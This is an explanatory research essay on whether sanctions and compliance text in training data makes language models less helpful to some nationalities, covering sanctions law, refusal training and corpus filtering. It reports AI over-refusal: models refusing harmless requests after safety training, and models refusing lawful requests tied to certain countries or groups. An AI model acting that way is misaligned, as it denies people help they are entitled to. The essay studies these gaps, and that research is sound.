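# Does sanctions and compliance text in training data make language models less helpful to some nationalities?

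## Background: how models learn to refuse, and what sanctions law restricts

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text, most of which comes from the web. Some of that text sets out whom a company may not serve. This "compliance text" includes sanctions regulations, export-control law, contract clauses, terms of service, and notices that a product is unavailable in the visitor's country. Researchers have found helpfulness gaps, meaning that some models refuse more often, or answer worse, when an otherwise identical request is linked to a different nationality or group. On the compliance-text account, these gaps arise because a model trained on many notices refusing service to Iranians, for example, learns to refuse them too. Other accounts attribute the gaps to safety training, censored source material, or developers who deliberately fit a model to a government's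 requirements.

Nobody appears to have tested the question directly by varying the amount of compliance text in training and measuring whom the model then refuses. Most of the evidence is by analogy, and judging it requires some knowledge of both language model training and sanctions law.

### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge corpus of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce that loss. The result is a base model, which continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

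The open model Olmo 3 illustrates the scale of training because its developers published every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering data, and then more briefly on long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the larger version. The post-training that followed, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, took about nine days.

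Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on prompts paired with the responses developers want (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Preference training comes next and uses comparisons between answers. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to people's choices and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (*Large Language Models*, 2026, an overview for engineers). Many recipes end with reinforcement learning against a fixed rule, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct.

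### Where refusals come from

Developers normally teach refusal during post-training. They include harmful requests with polite refusals in supervised fine-tuning, and they use pairs of answers in preference training, with the refusal marked as preferred. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways to build these pairs. A person can write the refusal, with the model's own unguarded reply as the rejected answer. Developers can also use a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation, to make the model refuse.

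Refusal then spreads to requests that nobody meant it to cover, which is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, through safety fine-tuning and found that its probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases. The proposed explanation is that training the model to refuse a toxic prompt also makes it more likely to refuse prompts it represents similarly. The measurement tracked only three representative cases, so the figure is more an illustration of the effect than an estimate of its size.

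Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured the trade-off on a larger scale, with safety data in 44 languages. They placed test requests inside jailbreaks, which are texts designed to defeat safety training. Supervised safety training cut the share of harmful requests that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct answered from 22.3% to 1.5%, but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 10.0% to 35.9%. A round of DPO then lowered refusals of harmless requests to 21.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these refusals rose only from 8.2% to 11.0%. Most of the extra refusals were partial or hedged, and human raters agreed with only 65% of the "benign" labels, so the true increase in wrongful refusals is probably smaller. The team also added short harmless requests to the training data, because otherwise almost all the short requests in it would have been paired with refusals.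 If developers have to keep models from treating length as a cue to refuse, a country name could plausibly become such a cue too.

Safety training is also changing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares OpenAI's o3, which was trained using refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, whose safety training focuses more on whether the answer is safe than on whether the request should be answered. Audits of older models may not apply to newer ones.

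Models can also learn to refuse during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrote web pages that scored as significantly harmful into dialogues in which an assistant declines, for use as pretraining text. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) is more relevant here. It took a partly trained copy of a small model, Pythia-1B, and continued its pretraining on 500 million tokens, using ordinary web text in one branch and safety text in the other. Both branches then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The safety branch ended up refusing 69.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 59.0% for the web branch, although its refusal rate had not been higher after supervised fine-tuning. Text from late in pretraining can therefore affect how often a model refuses after later training. This gives some support to the idea that compliance text makes models less helpful to some nationalities,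 but only by analogy, because the experiment used safety text and tested refusals of harmful prompts.

### Refusals that the model never learned

Servers also refuse some users before any prompt reaches a model. Jafarbeklou (2026), in *The Right to Science Under Siege*, tried a range of services from Tehran in December 2025. Google's Gemini returned a notice that the country was not supported, its NotebookLM gave an error page, and the software platform Docker refused the connection. Other sites load but do not verify Iranian phone numbers, which stops Iranian users even when they use a VPN.

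A download form can also restrict access by country. In *Banned for Iranian People*, a complaint on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, MustafaLotfi describes being refused one of Meta's open models after naming Iran on the registration form, then getting access to the same weights by registering from another account with a different country.

Content filters are harder to spot because they act after the model has replied. *RISA* (2026) describes a system that scores a model's first response using rules and a probe of the model's internal state, then keeps the response, enforces a refusal or has the model try again, without changing the weights. To the user, the result looks exactly like learned behavior, as does a refusal required by a system prompt. The cleanest way to test what a model has learned is to run its weights on one's own machine. The next best is to send every request from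 one account in one place, so that only the wording changes.

### What sanctions and export controls restrict

The documented cases in technology mostly involve US law. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers US sanctions, the broadest of which prohibit most dealings with an entire territory. In a list updated on October 26, 2026, OFAC names Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea, and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics in Ukraine. Russia faces bans on certain categories of trade but no general embargo. Syria is not on the list, but company notices from a few years ago routinely included it, and those notices are still on the web, where they can be collected as training data.

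Far more programs target listed persons. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) describes the main list, the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, which includes thousands of people and organizations around the world. Americans may not deal with them or with any entity at least half owned by blocked persons. Despite the word "nationals", OFAC lists people for their conduct or for a status such as a government post or a close family tie to a blocked person. OFAC also issues general licenses, which permit classes of otherwise prohibited transactions.

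Country-wide sanctions usually apply to people according to where they are and where they normally live. OFAC's *General License G* (2014), which until recently allowed academic exchanges with Iran, refers to persons "in Iran or ordinarily resident in Iran". Under that wording, the restriction covers a French citizen settled in Tehran but not an Iranian citizen settled in Toronto. The Cuba sanctions are an exception, as OFAC notes that they block most Cuban nationals, whether or not they appear on a list.

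Export controls are a separate body of law with their own regulator, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They cover goods, software and technical information, and their requirements depend on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what. They do not cover published information, the results of fundamental research or the content of catalog courses. A chatbot that explains textbook chemistry therefore seems to export nothing under these rules, whoever is asking, though sanctions may still apply to providing the service.

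### The deemed export rule

Export control does contain one important rule about nationality. Under BIS's *Part 734*, in the text current on August 17, 2026, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". Such a release can happen in a conversation. If the person is an Iranian engineer who later became a Canadian citizen, the release is treated as an export to Canada.

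An employer needs a license to share technology with a foreign employee only if sending the same technology to that person's home country would require one, according to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals" as exempt. For staff of companies abroad, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access" under the regulation, although substantive contacts with certain countries raise a presumption of risk.

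Paraphrases of the rules tend to leave out these limits. The same BIS page refers to a person's "country or countries of nationality", while the regulation refers only to the most recent one. UC San Diego's *Overview of Selected U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2026), guidance for university staff, mostly follows the residence test, but its summary of prohibited activities includes "receiving services performed by an Iranian". Models learn from guidance pages as well as regulations, so nationality may be more prominent in their training text than it is in law.

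### Over-compliance

Companies often over-comply with sanctions, denying more service than the law requires, to avoid legal risk. Jafarbeklou argues that banning all Iranian users costs companies less than distinguishing students from sanctioned bodies, because penalties are severe, the rules are ambiguous, and Iranian users bring in almost no revenue.

In December 2018 the workplace messaging company Slack updated its system for applying US embargoes and mistakenly closed some accounts. Slack explained in *An apology and an update* (2018) that it had relied on location, mainly inferred from IP addresses, and had no information about users' nationality or ethnicity. The Associated Press reported in *Slack* (2018) that people in Canada and Belgium were among those who complained; the company would not give a number. Slack said it would in future block connections from embargoed countries and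 restore travelers' access once they left.

Airbnb made a different mistake when it treated a passport, which shows citizenship, as proof of residence. The digital-rights group EFF reports that Amir Shafi, an Iranian national living in Switzerland, uploaded an Iranian passport to verify an account. Airbnb closed the account within hours, citing rules about "residents of certain countries".

Some employers have misread export controls as broader restrictions on foreigners. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) reports investigations in which employers broke discrimination law because they misunderstood the export rules, which contain no hiring requirements. The department settled with General Motors over this kind of discrimination against non-citizens. Whether models also misread compliance rules this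 way is a separate empirical question.

On March 23, 2026, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published a handbook that barred submissions from sanctioned institutions and linked to an OFAC search tool covering far more than the conference had to enforce. Baptista reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers objected and that the China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop funding attendance. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that the organizers had apologized by March 27. NeurIPS (2026) blamed the error on miscommunication with its lawyers, and the corrected policy excludes only persons on the SDN List and their affiliates.

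Some exclusions are required by sanctions law and are not over-compliance. On August 24, 2026, OFAC indefinitely suspended General License G and several other permissions (*Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses*, 2026). The testing company ETS then canceled its English and graduate-admission tests inside Iran but continued to serve Iranian nationals elsewhere, which follows the legal line almost exactly. Times Higher Education's *English language test ban in Iran 'unfair and counterproductive'* (2026) reports that Duolingo's test became unavailable both in Iran and to users with an Iranian ID. The ID restriction may be over-compliance, or it may be a rough proxy for ordinary residence in Iran, which a short trip abroad does not end. The suspension also complicates any audit of models, because an answer about Iranian students that was correct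 in July 2026 was wrong by September.

### Four things that studies vary

Experiments on helpfulness gaps change different parts of a request, and the law treats those parts differently.

| What changes | Example | Does US law turn on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's nationality | An Iranian asks how to set up a mail server | Rarely; the exceptions are most Cuban nationals and releases of controlled technology |
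| The country the request is about | Someone asks how people in Iran pay rent | Seldom for discussion, often for trade |
| The prompt language | Someone asks the mail-server question in Persian | No |
| The group for whom the work is done | Someone wants a mail server set up for a company in Tehran | Often, through the client's location or listing |

People readily treat one of these as a sign of another. EFF recounts that an Apple store employee in Georgia refused to sell an iPad to Sahar Sabet, an Iranian-American, after overhearing her speak Persian. A model could do the same, so an experiment that changes two of these at once cannot show which one affected the model's response.

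Neuwinger and colleagues separated the effect of language from that of local content, though they tested harmful requests. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct answered none of 200 such requests in English and an average of 13.7% across translated versions. In a twelve-language subset, the team then replaced generic terms with local organizations and events, keeping the rest of the wording fixed, and the share answered barely changed, from 14.0% to 13.3%. But fewer than half of the requests the model answered were answered in both versions, a change that an audit reporting only average refusal rates would have missed.

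## The hypothesis, its rivals and what each predicts

The compliance-text account requires four claims to all be true. Training data contains a lot of compliance text, the model learns from it to associate certain countries with being denied service, this association persists through post-training, and it changes answers to requests that no law restricts. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the account would have only about a 24% chance of being true.

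### What would break each link

Quantity is the easiest link to check, because anyone can search an open corpus. This link would fail if compliance text made up a negligible share of the corpus, or if developers removed most of it along with other duplicates and boilerplate. Some of this text is about AI itself. AFP's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* (2025) reports that Anthropic already withheld its commercial services from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In June 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported that a US order had made Anthropic block two models for all foreign nationals. Like the deemed export rule, that restriction depends on nationality. Text about whom AI systems may serve might influence a model more than a bank's terms of service would, but this is a guess.

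The association is harder to establish, because a model can learn that Iran is under embargo without becoming more likely to refuse Iranians. The hypothesis would fail at this step if a model continuing a customer-service exchange gave a refusal the same probability for an Iranian customer as for a Portuguese one. It would also fail if the model learned the law's conditions along with the country names. Those conditions are easy to miss because, as OFAC points out, many sanctions programs have a country in their name but apply only to listed people and organizations.

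The effect of compliance text could survive post-training, as the Pythia-1B experiment showed for safety text. This step of the hypothesis would fail if models trained with and without compliance text behaved alike after the same post-training. OECD's *AI Chatbots Circumvent EU Sanctions on Russian State Media* (2026) summarizes an investigation by Reporters Without Borders, which found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok reproduced sanctioned Russian outlets' content for users in the EU. This suggests that sanctions rules do not readily turn into refusals. But those sanctions restrict content, so the finding is only weak evidence about how the chatbots treat Russians.

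The last link in the hypothesis is that models also refuse requests the law does not cover. A model that declines to draft a contract for a company in Tehran may be applying sanctions law correctly, but declining to improve the CV of an Iranian in Toronto, whom the embargo does not cover, would go beyond the law. If models refused only what the law prohibits, this link would be false. A notice contains a refusal and perhaps a legal reason, but no badly done work, so the hypothesis explains refusals and needless legal warnings much better than wrong answers or insecure code.

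### The rival accounts

The safety-tuning account has the best-documented mechanism. Every harmful prompt in safety data also contains harmless wording, and training pairs both with refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part from such prompts and tested models on what remained. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of the harmless requests. With harmless examples mixed into the training, it still refused 71.4% of them, and 45.4% of loose paraphrases that dropped several details. The experiment did not involve nationality, but if safety data often mentions North Korean hackers or Iranian centrifuges, the country names could also become cues for refusal.

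Identity can affect refusals without sanctions text. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5's refusals varied with the user's stated age, gender and ethnicity, and with the football team the user supported, which sanctions don't target. The more conservative a team's fans, the more the model's refusals resembled those it gave conservatives (a correlation of 0.42).

The wording of refusals in the training data also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, varying only how the safety responses were written. They then asked harmless questions that sound alarming, like "How do I blow up a balloon?" Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of one set of these questions when the training responses opened with a stock refusal followed by reasons, and 71% when they gave only the reasons. The two versions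 were about equally safe on harmful requests. If pretraining works similarly, a bare notice of denial should teach a model to refuse more indiscriminately than a regulation that sets out its conditions would, so an experiment on compliance text should test the two separately.

On the censored-data account, a model can learn to refuse without being deliberately taught to, because state media and censorship change the web text it learns from. This can happen even if its developers have no connection with that state. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes research by scholars at American universities, who found US-built models vulnerable to foreign controls when trained on non-English text that governments had influenced. It also covers a separate study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The board could not determine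 why chatbots answered as they did, but suggested both biased data and companies' worries about liability as possible causes. Censored data could well explain slanted or evasive answers about politics, especially in the censored language, but it is a poor explanation for refusing an Iranian's request for software help.

State alignment is the most direct explanation where a government has told developers what to restrict. Chinese rules require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power or national unity. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, changing only the cities and the word for the government. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. One of them,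 Kimi, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined the same request set in China. The experiment doesn't show which stage of training produced the difference. Four American models also refused more requests set in China (22.9%, against none for the foreign democracy), which Chinese regulation is unlikely to explain.

Russian models have a similar pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that YandexGPT and GigaChat refuse most often when asked about Russian-born political figures, while Chinese companies' models refuse more about Chinese ones. This match between refusals and the developer's own government would be odd if the refusals came mainly from web text that all the developers share.

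The simplest rival explanation is a lack of data or skill. A model may do worse work for a place because it has seen less good text from there. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* raises this possibility for Tibet, which may have fewer high-quality programming sources. Sanctions could make the problem worse, because when software platforms block Iran, Iranian programmers presumably leave less public code and discussion for a model to learn from. Answers could then get worse as sanctions get stricter, as the compliance-text account predicts, even if the model learned nothing from denial notices.

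Refusals help to separate these two accounts, because a model that lacks knowledge can make up an answer instead. *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (2025) tested models on North Korea, about which reliable information is scarce. Even on verified topics, Gemini often refused while the other models never did, so thin data evidently does not force a model to refuse. The result also fits poorly with the compliance-text account, which predicts that different developers' models will behave alike, although the study tested questions about North Korea, not requests from North Koreans.

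### Ranking the countries

If compliance text causes the gap, more of it about a country should cause a larger gap for that country's nationals. The scope of US law suggests ranking Iran, North Korea and Cuba first because they are embargoed. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* places all three in Group E, for embargoed and terrorist-supporting countries, and places Russia and China in the less restricted Group D. Russia should rank above China because the US bans whole categories of trade with it and BIS applies licensing requirements to it beyond those in the standard country chart.

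Countries rank differently on other measures. *‘This is financial nuclear war’* (Wadhams, 2022) reported that Russia had overtaken Iran as the most sanctioned country, with more than 5,530 designations. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (CNAS, 2026) reports that Chinese people and companies received more new US listings in 2025 than those of any other country. *Which countries face the broadest international sanctions?* (Gaudiaut, 2026) puts North Korea, Iran and Myanmar at the top and Russia fifth. Anthropic's restrictions group China with Iran.

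The effect should depend on how much compliance text about each country a model has processed, and none of these rankings measures that. Researchers would have to count the text before looking at the refusals. Otherwise they could find a ranking that fits almost any result.

### What each account predicts

The table uses the ranking by scope of US law. Each entry is an inference about what one account predicts on its own, but several causes could operate in the same model.

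| Account | Who gets less help | Where the gap is largest | In base models? | Across developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance text | Iranians, North Koreans and Cubans; then Russians; then Chinese | Technology, finance and software; mostly refusals and legal warnings | Yes | Similar if they share web data |
| Safety tuning | Groups that harmful training prompts often mention | Requests that resemble those prompts | Little or none | Varies with the safety data |
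| Censored data | Groups that a state censors or vilifies | Politics, especially in the censored language | Yes | Similar if they share the censored text |
| State alignment | The developer's government's critics and enemies | Politically sensitive subjects | Only if developers also filtered the pretraining data | Follows the developer's government |
| Lack of data or skill | People from places with little good text | Local knowledge and less common languages; mostly errors | Yes | Similar, and smaller in stronger models |

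Cuba is especially useful for separating the effects of compliance text from those of safety tuning. It is under a broad US embargo, but it probably appears much less often than Iran or North Korea in harmful prompts about weapons and hacking. Yemen is not under a US embargo, but war and terrorism feature heavily in writing about it. If a model refused Cubans about as often as Iranians, and Yemenis much less often, the pattern would be hard to explain by safety tuning.

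Syria is a possible test of whether a model has retained an outdated rule. CNAS dates the effective end of the main US sanctions program to June 2025, but the old company notices remain online and BIS still lists the country in Group E. A developer can update a filter quickly, but the model's weights change only with further training. If a model running on a researcher's own machine kept refusing harmless requests from Syrians, plausible causes would include old compliance text and safety prompts about the Syrian war.

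A base model has no settled habit of refusing, so researchers have to test the prediction about base models by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to different continuations. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did something similar when they asked base and chat models which of two countries had acted more justifiably. They could not rule out biases in the base models that their questions failed to elicit. An association between a nationality and denial might likewise stay hidden until post-training taught the model to refuse. Finding a gap in a base model would therefore support the compliance-text account more than failing to find one would count against it.

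Comparing models from different developers is less informative if all the developers are American. *R1dacted* (2025) uses the term "local censorship" for cases where the model under test restricts a topic and a reference set of other models does not. If every American model refused Iranians, the refusals would not be local, but they could come from either shared web text or alignment with US policy, since the US government sanctions its adversaries. Chinese-developed models offer a better test. China does not share the US embargo on Cuba, so if a Chinese model refused to help a Cuban set up a mail server, alignment with the Chinese state would be a difficult explanation to support. The model might still have learned the refusal from an American model's answers, if its developers had trained it on them.

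### Groups that separate the accounts

If a model refuses to write ordinary software for the Islamic State, researchers can learn almost nothing about the cause, because compliance text, Chinese state alignment and safety tuning all predict refusal. The group is on a UN list that carries an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo, which bind member states under the UN Charter. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026) announced changes to that list in August, and China's foreign ministry posts Security Council notices about the list on its website.

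Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, is a better test. Western governments do not ban it or target it with sanctions, and its headquarters are in the United States, according to The Decoder. The state-alignment hypothesis predicts that Chinese models will refuse to help the group or help it poorly, and censored data could have a similar effect. The compliance-text hypothesis predicts ordinary help. However, the movement's name also appears in text about sanctions. The U.S. Senate's *Falun Gong and Victims of Forced Organ Harvesting Protection Act* (2026), a bill that reached the full Senate in July, would impose sanctions over forced organ harvesting in China. A model that learned only which names occur near the word "sanctions" could treat Falun Gong as a target of these sanctions, when the bill is meant to protect it.

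CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 often refused to write code for Falun Gong, which fits the state-alignment hypothesis. The test included no Iranian, Russian, North Korean or Cuban clients, so it could not measure a gap in helpfulness for the countries named most often in compliance text.

Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, is harder to interpret. It is politically sensitive in China, but it also appears often in US trade restrictions, because the US government presumes that goods made there involve forced labor. Poor service to a company in Xinjiang could therefore result from sanctions text, state alignment or censored data. An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing how a model treats a cotton exporter in Urumqi, the region's capital, and a Uyghur language school in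 Munich. US restrictions affect the exporter's goods but not the school, so a model that had learned the rules even roughly should help the school normally. If a Chinese model refused the school as well, that would suggest state alignment or censored data, unless the model had learned to treat every mention of Uyghurs as a sign of sanctions.

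## How much compliance text reaches the training data

Nobody appears to have published a count of sanctions or export-control text in language model training data. The nearest figures cover legal text in general. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by format and labeled 0.6% of it "Legal Notices", which covers terms of service, disclaimers, privacy policies and license agreements. Most of those pages presumably never mention sanctions, and plenty of sanctions text appears in news reports, forum posts and guidance, which belong to other formats, so the figure is only indirect evidence of how much compliance text reaches the training data.

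### What each kind of document could teach

Regulations state conditions, and a model that has learned that General License G depends on being "ordinarily resident in Iran" predicts its wording better. But much export-control law mentions no people or countries. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used topic modeling, which groups words that tend to occur together, and found topics in export-control text about integrated circuits, transmit and receive modules, and the processing power of data-center chips. Searching a corpus for "export control" would therefore return many pages that have no bearing on whom a company may serve.

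An export clause in a software license typically makes the user promise not to be in an embargoed country or on a sanctions list. It describes an eligible customer and doesn't show anyone being refused. Terms of service may add that the company can close accounts that break the rule. A notice such as "this service is not available in your country" is an actual refusal, and it gives no condition or reason. Given Kim and Kim's results on stock refusals, such notices seem the most likely documents to teach a model to refuse indiscriminately.

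Notices telling visitors that a service is unavailable in their country may be among the rarest compliance texts in training data. A website normally shows them only to visitors from a blocked country, so a crawler that connects from the United States gets the ordinary page. The notice often does not name the country, and then even a crawled copy would not link denial to a particular nationality. A crawler can more easily collect help pages that list unsupported countries and posts by people who quote the notice.

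University guidance also tells people to ask first. UC San Diego instructs staff to consult its export-control office before engaging "in any manner" with people who live in Iran, and its list of activities that need review includes online courses taken while temporarily outside Iran. A model that learned from such pages might hedge or refer the user to a lawyer rather than refuse outright.

News reports about sanctions mostly describe what governments do. *An Annotated Commodity News Corpus for Event Extraction* (2021) labels who imposed each embargo and on whom. One of its sentences is about the Trump administration's sanctions on Venezuela. A model could learn from that sentence that Venezuela is under sanctions, but the sentence doesn't describe anyone refusing a customer.

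A simple search for phrases about denial would count both refusal notices and complaints about them. But the Hugging Face user who could not download Meta's model after naming Iran was objecting to the restriction, and a model trained on many such posts might become more sympathetic to Iranian users.

### From web page to corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web that includes legal pages. *Privacy at Scale* (2020) searched the web addresses in Common Crawl's May 2019 archive, which covered 2.65 billion pages, for likely privacy policies. Common Crawl revisits popular sites, so one company's terms of service can enter the archive many times.

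Some compliance text is first lost when software extracts the text from a page. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The extraction tool chosen for FineWeb kept less boilerplate and menu text than Common Crawl's own text files contain, so an export notice in a page's footer could be removed at this step.

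The next filters delete individual lines. C4, an older corpus that developers still use, drops any line containing one of six phrases. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists them as "terms of use", "privacy policy", "cookie policy" and three phrases about using cookies. The list doesn't include "terms of service" or any word about sanctions, so the filter would delete "By accepting these Terms of Use, you confirm that you are not in Iran" but keep "You may not use this service if you are in Iran." *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that C4 also drops lines without closing punctuation, which would remove the country names from a bulleted list.

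FineWeb's developers kept C4's rule about policy phrases, which removed less than 0.5% of tokens in their tests, but left out the punctuation rule because it removed about 30%. *Dolma* (2024) explains that the original Dolma corpus adopted only the punctuation rule, so its main web data lost no lines for mentioning terms of use.

A fair amount of legal boilerplate reaches the training data. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had GPT-4o mini label 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents, and 0.91% of the lines ended up in a category for low-quality legal and administrative content. Two people who checked a sample agreed with the model reasonably well (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The category covers only text the team thought worth removing, so a clearly written paragraph from a regulation could have been labelled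 clean.

### Repeated text

Deduplication probably affects compliance text more than most writing, because companies reuse standard clauses. An early step in building the Dolma corpus removed about 70% of paragraphs, mainly headers and navigation. Later steps removed pages with the same web address, then identical documents, then identical paragraphs. But exact matching misses a clause if each company has inserted its own name. Dolma's developers also removed repetitive text, such as license statements, from the start of files in the code portion of the corpus.

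FineWeb's method catches looser copies, treating documents as duplicates if they are roughly 75% similar. It keeps one document from each cluster but does this separately for each of the 96 snapshots, so a notice that stayed online throughout could appear up to 96 times. Penedo and colleagues also tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, but models trained on the larger set did better.

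Keeping one copy per snapshot gives extra weight to notices that stay up for years. Some of these notices may be outdated, since *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) reports that companies regularly over-comply by keeping restrictions in place after sanctions end.

Olmo 3's developers, Ettinger and colleagues, removed repetition more thoroughly. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Filters for spam, length, language and similar features left 38.8 billion, and removing exact and near copies left 9.8 billion. They kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near copies, so a company's updated notice could replace a version that still listed Syria. They then deleted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (about 80 words of English), keeping at least one copy of each, and also deleted short strings between two repeated passages. This could remove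 most copies of a long standard contract even if the company names differed, but a one-sentence notice could remain on thousands of otherwise different pages.

### Quality scores and mixing

Developers then score pages for quality and discard the worst or repeat the best. Wettig and colleagues measured how two widely used filters change a corpus. The FineWeb-Edu filter favors educational text, while the DCLM filter favors text that resembles a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

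| Share of tokens | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal notices | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Politics (any format) | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |

The DCLM filter cuts legal notices to about a fifth of their original share and increases the share of pages where people argue and complain. A corpus filtered this way might contain more discussion of sanctions than actual refusals of service, which would weaken the claim that compliance text makes models less helpful to some nationalities. Olmo 3's quality classifier is trained in a similar way, with more chat data among its examples of good text.

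Dolma also includes 80 billion tokens from Reddit, but only from comments of at least 500 characters with at least three votes, and posts of at least 400 characters. This filter would keep long, popular complaints about blocked accounts but exclude short ones.

In the last step, developers decide how much of each source to use. Ettinger and colleagues divided their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then repeated the best pages up to seven times. The final mix contains 4.51 trillion tokens of web text. If legal notices make up 0.1% to 0.2% of that, as they do after the filters in the table, the model processed 4.5 to 9 billion tokens of legal notices. If 1% of those tokens are about sanctions, which is a pure guess, the total would be 45 to 90 million tokens. That is enough for hundreds of thousands of short notices, but only 0.001% to 0.002% of the web text. By comparison, the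 safety branch of the Pythia-1B experiment trained on 500 million tokens.

The true amount could be well above or below this estimate. Wettig and colleagues' classifier gives each page one label, for its most prominent format, so an export clause at the bottom of a product page counts as part of the product page. The classifier also makes mistakes, and even a small error rate across the corpus can distort the figure for a category as rare as legal notices.

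Some developers deliberately add legal text. The Pile of Law contains court opinions, contracts and administrative rules, and the Common Pile, a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes US government documents. US regulations are in the public domain, but most companies' terms of service are copyrighted, so the Common Pile should contain many sanctions rules and relatively few company notices. If a model trained only on the Common Pile showed the same helpfulness gap as one trained on ordinary web text, company notices would be an unlikely cause.

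### How to count sanctions text

Tools already exist for a proper count of compliance text in training data. What's In My Big Data, by Elazar and colleagues, searches and counts text across whole corpora, and Xu and colleagues used it to find documents related to 32 US Supreme Court cases. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) presents another full-text search tool for training data. Infini-gram counts phrases using a suffix array, which lists every position in a corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in that list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and last.

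Researchers could start by searching for phrases such as "embargoed countries" and "not available in Iran", then read a random sample of the results to see how many are rules, notices, news or complaints. They would also have to check for relevant documents that the search missed. C4 is hosted in both cleaned and uncleaned versions, and searching both would show how much of this text the filters remove. For Olmo 3, the count should use the final mix, so that a page the model trains on seven times is counted seven times. It should also include later training stages, since the second stage of base-model training includes about 6 billion tokens of instruction examples.

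Ranking the countries requires another choice. If what matters is the total amount of denial text, researchers should compare raw counts. If a model instead learns how typical denial is of a country, they should adjust for how often each country appears. Wettig and colleagues use a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information to compare topics with formats, and it would work here too:

NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / log[1 / p(x, y)]

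Here p(x) is the share of documents that mention a country, p(y) is the share that contain a denial phrase, and p(x, y) is the share with both. NPMI is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they always occur together. In an invented example, 200,000 documents in a corpus of one billion contain a denial phrase. Iran appears in 10 million documents, 100,000 of which contain such a phrase, and Cuba appears in 4 million, 80,000 of which contain one. Iran has the higher raw count, but Cuba has the higher NPMI (0.49 against 0.42), so the choice of measure can reverse the ranking.

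A raw count of mentions may show no difference among the embargoed countries, because company notices tend to list them together. It would be more useful for comparing those countries with Russia and China.

### What a count of political text found

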